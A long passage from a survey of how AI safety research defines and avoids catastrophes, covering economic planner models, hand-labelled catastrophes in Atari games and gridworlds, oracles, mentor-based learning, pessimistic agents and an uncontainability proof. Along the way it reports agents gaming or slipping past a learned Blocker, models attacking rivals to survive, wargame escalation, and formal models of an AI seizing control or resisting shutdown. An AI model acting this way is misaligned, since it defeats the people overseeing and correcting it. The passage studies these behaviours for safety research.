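or the natural logarithm of c when θ (theta) is 1. Consumption is measured in multiples of subsistence, the minimum that keeps a person alive, so subsistence has a utility of 0. The dead also get 0. Extinction therefore enters the sum as a stream of zeros that begins on the day everyone dies.

θ sets the curvature, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1 or less, utility can grow without limit. When it is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. If W₀ is the total discounted utility without the takeover and W₁ the total with a takeover that goes well, the planner accepts a chance p of immediate extinction as long as (1 − p) × W₁ is at least W₀. Growiec and Prettner also ask how long extinction would have to be delayed for the planner to accept it as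 a certainty. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, their tables give these limits:

| θ | Highest possible utility in a year | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no limit | anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | no limit | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00115% | 379 years |

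At θ = 0.7, utility grows faster than the discount rate shrinks it, so the good outcome has infinite value and justifies any risk of death below 100%. At θ = 2, people's utility is already so close to its maximum that growth can add almost nothing. Growiec and Prettner use 1.5 as their baseline because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. They caution that these estimates come from individuals' choices about their own consumption and may not show how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

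A more patient planner accepts a higher chance of immediate extinction, but accepts certain extinction only if it comes later. With θ = 1, reducing the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 34% to 88%, because the planner gives more weight to the wealth that follows if the gamble succeeds. The planner also cares more about the centuries that extinction would take away, so the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 30 years away to 267.

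The figures also depend heavily on how far above subsistence people are today. The published limits follow from the formulas only if current consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks more like a year's spending in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. If current consumption were 50 times subsistence, the same formulas would limit the acceptable chance of extinction to 1.1% at θ = 2, 8.8% at θ = 1.5 and 68% at θ = 1. The limit still falls steeply as θ rises, but the baseline limit is about thirty times higher than the one in the table.

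The planner's utility depends only on consumption and survival, so nothing in it represents a working off switch. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment, along with extinction, toward the probability of "doom". But in their best outcome, "cornucopia", an AI has also taken over, and people can no longer interfere with its decisions. C could count as either doom or cornucopia. The planner would have no reason to avoid C, because its 100 people are well fed, even if they would have voted to leave.

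## Catastrophes marked by hand in games and gridworlds

Training an AI to avoid catastrophes requires telling it when one has happened, perhaps thousands of times. The definitions that philosophers, legislators and economists use are too hard to apply that often, so experimenters have mostly used an approach that Kovarik calls lazy. They pick some states of a game, label them catastrophic and count how often a learning program reaches them. The early experiments date from 2016 to 2018 and used programs far weaker than today's.

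### Three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether a program could learn a video game without causing a single catastrophe. They acknowledged that Atari games don't contain any, since researchers don't care if a program dies millions of times while learning. So they stipulated one for each game:

- In Pong, the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen.
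- In Space Invaders, the player shoots their own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the bird dies on Level 1.

Moving to the bottom of the screen isn't a bad move in ordinary Pong. The team chose only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which can be prevented by changing the action at the last moment. For example, a paddle that is about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Losing a point often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The human overseer therefore didn't need to be good at the game, only to recognize when a catastrophe was about to happen.

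For the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent (the learning program) chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions, and set it to err on the side of blocking. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

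Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent can score more by dying. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote instead. The Blocker presumably failed there because the position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut deaths by a factor of 20.

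The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could get in a whole game, yet the catastrophes never stopped. The cause in Pong was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned about situations it no longer meets. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred episodes. It attempted none once the researchers switched off its learning and made it always take its top-rated action.

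The other obstacle was the human time needed for labeling, which grows as catastrophes become rarer. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. It was that quick only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if an agent attempted a catastrophe once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

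The Pong zone was arbitrary, and the Blocker would presumably have learned a zone at the top of the screen just as well. It still worked when the team attached it to an agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. This is good evidence that a network can imitate an overseer who applies a simple rule. The experiment could not test whether the overseer's rule was right, because nothing in Pong counts as a catastrophe apart from that rule.

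The Blocker had another advantage that a real overseer might lack, since no move in Pong could switch it off. In the village, the machine has a move that can switch off the overseer. An overseer who blocks only Clear prevents extinction every time, but the machine's best policy is then to seize control, as it was in the version of the village without Clear.

### Danger states and intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) tried to stop agents from forgetting to avoid catastrophes, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first posted in 2016. They compared an ordinary agent to a self-driving car that must occasionally hit a few pedestrians to remember not to.

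The method starts with a set of known catastrophe states. A danger state is one from which a catastrophe is fewer than k steps away, where k is the "fear radius". Each time the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program stores the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. A second network, the fear model, learns to tell the two groups apart. Half of its training examples always come from the stored danger states, so it keeps training on old catastrophes even after catastrophes become rare.

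The agent learned by adjusting its estimate of each action's value towards a target. Leaving out discounting, the target with intrinsic fear is

target = r + (best estimated value from s′) − λ × F(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, F(s′) is the fear model's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe is near, and λ (lambda) scales the penalty.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces average reward only slightly if a good policy would avoid danger anyway. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, then the optimal policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward. The experimenters set λ to 40 in one toy game, where this bound tells us something only if ε is below 2.5%.

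They labelled every lost life as a catastrophe, and the results varied by game:

| Game | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker, a hill with more reward near the top and a fatal edge | every agent stopped dying within 14 runs, while ordinary agents kept walking off |
| Cart Pole | far better than the ordinary agent, with a fear radius of 20 |
| Asteroids | higher scores and fewer lives lost |
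| Freeway | learned to cross the road, while the ordinary agent never scored |
| Seaquest | higher scores, but about as many lives lost |

In Cart Pole, a radius of 5 sometimes failed because five steps before the pole fell it was already too late to save it. The Seaquest result is more worrying. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the game may offer strong incentives to trade lives for points, and an agent may accept a finite penalty in exchange for a larger reward.

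Danger states also produce odd results in the village. Suppose D, the empty village, is the only catastrophe state and the fear radius is 5. A is one step from D and B is two steps away, so both are danger states. C is not, because nothing leads from C to D. If F is 1 in A, B and D and 0 in C, and λ is 1, then clearing the village scores 18 instead of 28. Seizing control still scores 19, so it becomes the best policy, as it did when D had an output score of −100. But the fear penalty also lowers the score for waiting from 10 to 0.

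Even if the machine waits, as the designers want, it is in a danger state every year, because it could clear the village at any time. Lipton and colleagues accept that their idea makes little sense if every state is one step from every other, but they reply that the physical world isn't like that, since a parked car can't be underwater a second later. That is a fair answer for cars, but a machine that could kill everyone at any moment would be much more like the one in the village.

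### A box in a corner

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each of their small grid environments two scores. One is the reward the agent receives, which is a proxy. The other is a "performance function", which the agent never sees and which serves as the true reward.

In one environment, a box blocks the direct path to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The shortest route takes five steps and earns 45 points, but it requires pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. Pushing the box sideways takes two more steps and earns 43 points, and the agent can still push it back. A hidden score deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, so the shorter route scores 35 and the longer one 43.

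The box stands for whatever a robot might damage on its way, such as a vase or a person. That connection exists only in the explanation, as it does for the button that ends humanity in Kovarik's gridworld. The deduction is also finite, so if the detour took more than ten extra steps, pushing the box into the corner would earn the higher hidden score. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, reserved "catastrophic" for actions that the overseer found unacceptable under any circumstances.

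The two learning programs that Leike and colleagues tested did not take into account whether the box could be moved back. This was expected, because their reward did not depend on it. The team wanted methods that would generalise, such as a bias towards reversible actions, which needs no list of catastrophes. They warned that training on the hidden score wouldn't count as progress.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later tested four language models on text versions of the same grids without explaining the goals. In the off-switch environment, a tile may shut the agent down for the rest of the episode, and a button disables the tile. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.27 on the hidden score, about the maximum. But its written reasoning described the shutdown tile as an item to collect and, after a shutdown, concluded that the item had been picked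 up. The model scored high because it misread the board, and a more capable model that read the board correctly might behave worse.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested whether a model could work out the hidden rule from warnings. After each round of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash was told which steps had been dangerous, but not why, and wrote rules for its next attempts. In the box environment, after at most nine attempts, both reached a median hidden score of 43 with no warnings in the final round. When they could reflect only on the reward, they scored 35.

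Gallego computes the warnings from the hidden score, and he responds to the objection that this is circular because anyone who can build the warning system could simply write the safety rule. He replies that recognising a dangerous action is easier than explaining it. A reviewer might see that a push had caused a problem without being able to say that pushing from the north is what matters. This is plausible for boxes, which a reviewer can watch many times, but no one would be left to review an extinction. Gallego also tested false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, Claude's hidden score across five gridworlds fell by 15% on average. He did not test a system that misses real dangers, which is the more serious error if a catastrophe can happen only once.

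### An oracle that marks whole transcripts

Labels on single states or steps miss harms that are visible only in the whole history, such as messages spelled out over many moves in Go. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first posted in May 2016), Paul Christiano proposed labeling the whole history instead. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once.

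An agent in his scheme goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward and a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. During training, an oracle can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, even an invented one, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Once it is acting, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

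The oracle should mark a transcript only if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
2. The agent's observations were plausible ones that people have a right to expect it to handle.

Under these conditions, what counts as a catastrophe depends partly on whether the machine's decision is to blame. If a meteorite killed everyone in the village while the machine waited, the oracle would have no decision to mark as catastrophic. But it might mark a gamble that happened to leave the village in A, because the decision was the same as one that led to disaster.

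With unlimited time, the designers could search every possible environment for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript, add that transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found no more. This search takes exponentially long, so Christiano replaces it with a game between the agent and an adversary that plays the part of the environment. The two take turns until they have produced a transcript. If it is catastrophic, the agent gets −1, the adversary gets +1, and the count of games starts again. If not, the adversary gets −1 and they play another game. The agent moves on to a real episode only after N games in a row without a catastrophe. The hope is that the world won't produce a catastrophe if a skilled adversary can't. Christiano says that this approach has serious problems and doesn't think it can work on its own.

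The scheme also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophic transcripts whatever the environment does. In the comments, Rohin Shah pointed out that this assumption fails if the environment can do anything computable and the oracle looks only at what happened. For any observation that the oracle would mark as catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of the agent's actions. The scheme therefore needs either a limit on the environment or an oracle that judges decisions as well as outcomes.

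Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the two conditions already require the oracle to judge decisions. Shah said he had been asking how an oracle could do this in practice, and that it would cover only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. They eventually agreed that the essay should have said that the oracle must judge decisions. This requirement is demanding, since an oracle for the village would have to decide whether seizing control is a catastrophically bad decision. The adversary can't help with that because it learns from the oracle's marks. For powerful systems, whose harmful actions might look innocent to a person, Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of humans and AIs that is more competent than the system it judges.

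*ANCHOR* (2026) applies a related idea to current AI agents that type commands into a computer. It scores the record of each agent's actions for catastrophic risk, based on what those actions could lead to rather than on harm that occurred. Scores above 70 indicate a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. When a second AI acted as auditor, between 78% and 83% of the records from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 70.

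### Nuclear wars, hospitals and takeovers

Recent toy worlds use labels that sound much more like real catastrophes. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which language models ran eight nations through a 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 preset options. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also puts models through simulated nuclear crises and describes the stakes as existential. But in a game with preset options, the designers include a nuclear strike as one of the options and decide what follows from it.

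*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) places four AI agents beside a power grid that "powers human hospitals and homes" and has them try to survive for 13 turns. The program's state includes a shared battery level and a running count of transgressions, but the hospital patients appear only in a sentence of description.

Loss of control is also marked by hand. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) has a shutdown state and an absorbing state in which humans can no longer deactivate the AI. The AI can reach the absorbing state by confronting its overseers, which carries a one-time penalty and by assumption always succeeds. This is similar to the village's Seize action. The model can show when confrontation would benefit the AI, but not whether a real AI could win. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated society of language-model agents that ran for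 15 days, a vote can permanently delete an agent, so the irreversible loss is to the agents themselves.

Unlike the Atari agents, a language model reads a description of its world, so the wording of a label such as "catastrophe" can change the behaviour that the experimenter wants to measure. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulated world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials under the default instructions and in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game, although nothing real was at stake in either case. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both prompts. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per condition, and the exact percentages deserve little weight.

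## Avoiding irreversible mistakes that nobody has listed

Hand-written labels cover only the catastrophes that somebody has already thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020) note in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that if designers could define every bad outcome, they could program an agent to avoid them all, but that defining them all is infeasible in a sufficiently complex world. Some researchers therefore look at the structure of an event instead of its content, such as whether it can be undone and whether anything like it has happened before. An agent could in principle check for either warning sign without knowing what would be bad about the event.

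### The death of the agent

For a learning agent, the most obvious irreversible event is its own end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable learner. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. They offer two definitions of death:

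- Death as missing probability. A model of the environment gives a probability for each possible next percept. If these probabilities add up to only 0.9, there is a 0.1 chance that no percept arrives. An agent that receives no percept can never act again, so this shortfall is its chance of dying.
- Death as a state. The agent receives the same special percept at every later step, whatever it does.

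Martin and his co-authors prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, modelling death as missing probability is equivalent to modelling it as a death-state, provided that the death percept has a reward of 0. The proof replaces the missing probability with an equal chance of entering the death-state. Steps that never happen and steps with a reward of 0 both add nothing to the total reward, so every policy keeps the same value.

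Because of that zero, an agent avoids certain death if its rewards are all positive and seeks it if they are all negative. Suppose the machine in the village could also destroy itself after the first year. Measured by output, this would be worth 1, compared with 10 for waiting and 28 for clearing. If the designers subtracted 4 from every year's output, waiting would be worth −30, clearing −12 and self-destruction −3. Subtracting a constant normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but here self-destruction moves from last to first because a destroyed machine stops losing 4 a year.

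AIXI also becomes too confident that it will survive. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal probability to a perfectly safe world and to one that has a 1% chance of killing it each year. After surviving for 100 years, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only 27%, even if it lives in that world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, shrinks towards zero however dangerous its environment is. Only its own death could correct the estimate, and it cannot learn from that. It can still expect to die if it does something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

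All of these results concern the death of the agent, not of its makers. In D, the empty village, everyone else is dead, but the machine is alive in the missing-probability sense because it still receives percepts and collects 3 a year. If the villagers press the off switch in A, the machine dies and nobody is hurt. Without its condition on reward, the death-state definition would also, oddly, cover a machine that saw the same empty village and collected the same 3 every year, or an agent in a paradise where nothing ever changed.

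### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, are concerned with the harm an agent does. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and crashes of robotic vehicles. In each round of their model, the agent sees an input and then either chooses an action or asks a mentor, a trusted human or policy that chooses for it. The payoff of a round is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that there has been none so far. The agent's aim is to maximise the product of the payoffs,

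μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T rounds.

Most learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, which makes a large difference for catastrophes. An agent with a payoff of 0.99 every year looks very safe on average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Another agent might be perfectly safe for 99 years and certain to cause a catastrophe in the hundredth. Both agents' payoffs add up to 99, but the product is about 0.37 for the first and 0 for the second. To keep the total risk over a century below 1%, an agent would have to keep the risk in each year below about 0.01%.

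The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor, so it needs some way to apply advice about one situation to another. Plaut and his co-authors assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L is a fixed number. The left side is the change in risk if the agent faces x but takes the action the mentor chose for x′. For instance, a doctor who knows what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably knows what to do about a 3.1 mm spot.

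This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, there are worlds in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. They construct such a world by dividing the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in any other.

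Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and an L of 1. Each wrong action then carries at most a 0.005% risk of catastrophe. If the agent asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it will be wrong in about half of them. Over a million rounds, these small risks add up, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 80,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. The exact conditions use the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor has chosen that action for a similar input,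 and asks for help if not. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

Nobody has to tell this agent which outcomes are catastrophic. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. But the guarantee does depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 20% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent that matches it perfectly also has a 20% chance. Plaut and his co-authors suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

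### Worlds with no way back

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. If an early mistake leaves the agent in a permanently worse world, the comparison measures the agent only against how well the mentor would have done from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two actions. One leads to Heaven, which gives high reward forever, and the other to Hell, which gives low reward forever. An agent in Hell does as well as anyone could there, so a comparison that starts in Hell would count it as a success.

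They instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each act separately, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent falls further behind at every later step by the full difference between their rewards. The agent can't tell from the starting state which action leads where, so without help or prior knowledge no agent can be sure of doing well. It might miss Heaven by avoiding an untried action, or end up in Hell by trying it.

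Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm with the earlier guarantee also works in such worlds without any changes. The argument treats the chances of moving into various sets of states as payoffs. Because the guarantee holds for all suitable payoffs at once, the agent must end up in nearly the same states as the mentor with nearly the same probabilities. It therefore earns nearly the same reward. The final theorem says that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero as the number of steps grows. It holds even if there are infinitely many states and some changes are permanent, under these assumptions:

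- The agent sees the whole state.
- It knows the class of policies that contains the mentor's policy, and the class is simple enough to learn.
- It can calculate exactly how far the current state is from earlier ones.
- If it uses the mentor's action from a nearby state, the chances of what happens next change only slightly.

The authors say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Calculating the distances exactly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The number of questions also grows almost as fast as the number of steps when states have many dimensions. With ten dimensions and T steps, it grows as T^(21/22), which is about 530,000 for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. An initial set of recorded examples might reduce the number of questions considerably.

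### Irreversible states and irreparable harm in the village

C and D are irreversible and B is not, and anyone can check this without knowing what the states stand for. But permanence doesn't distinguish a disaster from a lasting improvement. Suppose the machine had a fifth action, Cure, that led to a new state, G, in which 100 healthy people run their own affairs forever and the true reward is 1 a year. G is as permanent as D. Curing at once would have a true value of 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 8 for waiting, so a machine that never took an irreversible step would miss the best policy available.

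A mentor avoids this problem by supplying the missing judgement. In the village, the machine makes a real choice only in A, so it needs to ask the mentor only once. A mentor who followed the true reward would choose Cure if it existed and otherwise wait, whichever of the two values they gave C.

B shows that a harm can be irreparable without leaving the world in an irreversible state. The village recovers, but the 80 people who died don't come back. The examples in Plaut et al. are also of this kind, since the world goes on after a car crash. If the deaths in B count as a catastrophe, each gamble has a payoff of 0.9 and ten gambles have a combined payoff of only 0.35.

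### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter base their approach on novelty. Their agent has a collection of world-models, each of which gives the chances of future observations and rewards for any sequence of actions. The agent assigns a probability to every model and updates these probabilities as it learns. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward it gets under any of these models, and follows the policy with the highest score.

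Suppose an unfamiliar action would earn 0.9 in a model with probability 60%, 0.8 in one with 25% and 0.1 in one with 11%, with the remaining 4% spread over other models. With β at 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and values the action at 0.8. With β at 0.95, it considers all three and values the action at 0.1. If a familiar action earns 0.5 in every model, the more pessimistic agent chooses it instead.

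An agent like this would never explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent picks a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if every action it could take has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring goes to zero.

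Their main safety result is the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. An event E is a set of histories, each ending in an action, so it happens at the moment somebody acts. The theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that does so, or E never happens. The probability of this is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

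where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and c measures how plausible a certain distorted copy of that model is.

The distorted copy is identical to the true world until E happens, after which it gives a reward of 0 forever. Before E, both models predict the same observations, so their relative probabilities never change. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy among the models it considers, and any action that causes E is worth nothing in that copy. The agent therefore does something else, or defers to the mentor if every option is worth nothing in the worst case.

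This argument works only if the distorted copy is one of the agent's world-models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by giving the agent every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The limits might, for example, let computing time grow no faster than some power of the number of steps. A program must be able to check at every step whether E has happened without exceeding those limits. The designers don't need to be able to describe E or recognize it immediately. But the theorem doesn't cover an action's delayed fatal effect if working out that effect takes too much computation.

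The required level of pessimism, β, can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor would raise w, but this doesn't affect c. The β in the theorem also depends on the event. For any given β, the formula offers some assurance only for events whose distorted copies are plausible enough, and nobody can check this for an event nobody has thought of.

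### Who takes the last step

The theorem concerns who takes the action that causes the event, and that is not always who is responsible for it. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns ½. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

Let E be the event that an observer who sees all the choices becomes 99% sure that they don't come from a fair coin. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually when the agent makes most of them. The theorem still applies, so a very pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that causes E, which means the mentor probably will. The agent can make choices until one more head would cause E, and then leave the next choice to the mentor.

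In this example the outcome is harmless and even desirable, because the agent has found a better policy than the mentor's. But an agent could in the same way bring a mentor close to a dangerous event that the mentor would never have approached alone. The mentor might then cause the event without realizing how close it was.

### Novelty in the village

Suppose a mentor has run the village for years and has always waited. The two structural tests then give these results for the machine's other actions:

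| Action | Where it leads | Can the village return to A? | Has anyone done it before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | A, or B with chance 0.1 | yes, but without the 80 dead | no |
| Seize | C | no | no |
| Clear | D | no | no |
| Cure | G | no | no |

A sufficiently pessimistic machine would probably not be the first to take any of these actions. This prevents extinction, permanent dependence and a gamble with 80 lives without anyone having to list them. It also prevents the cure, unless the mentor thinks of it. Without the cure, the village loses 1.8 in true value.

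The protection ends once the event has happened. This makes no difference for C and D, because they are permanent, but it matters for B. Suppose the mentor once took the gamble and the village was lucky. The event "somebody gambles" has then already happened, so the theorem no longer stops the machine from gambling. The event "the village has fallen into B" is still new, but the machine can't tell when it acts whether the gamble will go wrong. The theorem would still hold if the machine gambled, lost and then deferred to the mentor. Pessimism would still make gambling less attractive, since B is worth nothing in the worst case, but it wouldn't rule gambling out.

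The theorem also covers a second gamble, with its own value of c, if the gamble is described as a new event. But the thousandth year of waiting is then a new event too, so a designer needs to count only events with simple descriptions for novelty to be useful. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that even these events never run out. However long the agent has been running, the simplest event that has not yet happened is still surprisingly simple.

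The same paper shows why keeping an agent close to ordinary human behaviour can't replace a mentor. Developers often train a model to maximise reward while penalising it for departing from a base model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that after a simple unprecedented event, an agent can pursue almost any simple goal nearly as well as possible while incurring only a small penalty. The penalty is small because an imitator that has never seen people in such a situation still assigns some probability to them behaving that way.

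### Golden handcuffs

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their guarantee makes the agent intractable. Nobody could run it unless its collection of world-models was very simple, and they offer it as an ideal for others to approximate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the idea but simplifies the agent. The new agent maximises average expected reward in the usual way, without searching for the worst case. It is cautious because its world-models allow a large negative reward, −L, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

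An agent that has always received good rewards has little to gain from change and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 99 and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 a step if it carries on as before. A new plan would earn 1 a step if it worked, but the agent thinks it has a probability p of leading to −99 a step forever. The plan is then worth 1 − 100p a step, so the agent rejects it if p is more than 0.2%. If even the best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the agent's expectations recover.

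Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of this falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and they give a rate for this, which the earlier work did not. The mentors need to know a safe action but, unlike the human overseer in the Atari experiments, don't have to recognize every dangerous one.

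Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and stops at exactly that moment. They prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple condition before a mentor has triggered it. They also remove the dependence on the true environment's complexity that weakened Cohen and Hutter's bound. But a condition counts as simple only if a short program can detect it from the agent's observations. A program that detects from camera images that everyone is dead might be very long, even though the condition is easy to state in English.

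This agent is also uncomputable, because it uses the same kind of prior as AIXI. A working version would have to replace the ideal predictor with something like a trained neural network. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies how this replacement affects the guarantees. A network can have a very small average error on its training data and still make large errors in situations that are rare in that data. A planner that relies on the network tends to choose the actions whose results the network overestimates.

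Suwandi proves that the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

δ + √(0.35 × c × η)

on a scale from 0 to 1. Here η (eta) is the network's average error in training, measured in bits. The number c is a cut-off that the analyst chooses, and δ (delta) is the chance that the policy enters a situation more than c times as common under that policy as in training. If η is 0.001 and c is 100, the second term is about 0.19. The δ term can be as large as 1 however well the network has learned its training data.

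An approximate agent can be made to err on the side of asking for help. Suwandi derives a stricter threshold under which it defers whenever the ideal agent would, at least over a limited number of steps. But he also gives a counterexample in which the two agents agree on when to defer, yet the guarantee of avoiding an event in each environment doesn't carry over to the approximate agent. The ideal agent avoids untried actions because its prior includes worlds in which they end badly, but training a network on past records doesn't teach it to predict those outcomes. If the mentor had always waited, a network could predict anything about clearing the village without affecting its training score.

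## Harm as a given yes-or-no test in proofs and safety specifications

An agent that relies on novelty can avoid some harms without a definition of harm. Other researchers assume they are given a harm predicate, a yes-or-no test for whether a state, a history or a program counts as harmful. They ask whether a computer could apply the test in advance, and how to limit the chance of harm under uncertainty about how the world works.

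### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) whether one program could check if another will harm people. They had already given the proof in a 2016 preprint of the same title. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The harming problem is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans and FALSE if it doesn't. The function must always finish and must be right for every program and input.

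The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that reads any program's code, checks whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

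Alfonseca and his co-authors then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and does two things:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time.

T is isolated from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I. If Harm existed, computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would determine whether T stops on I. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

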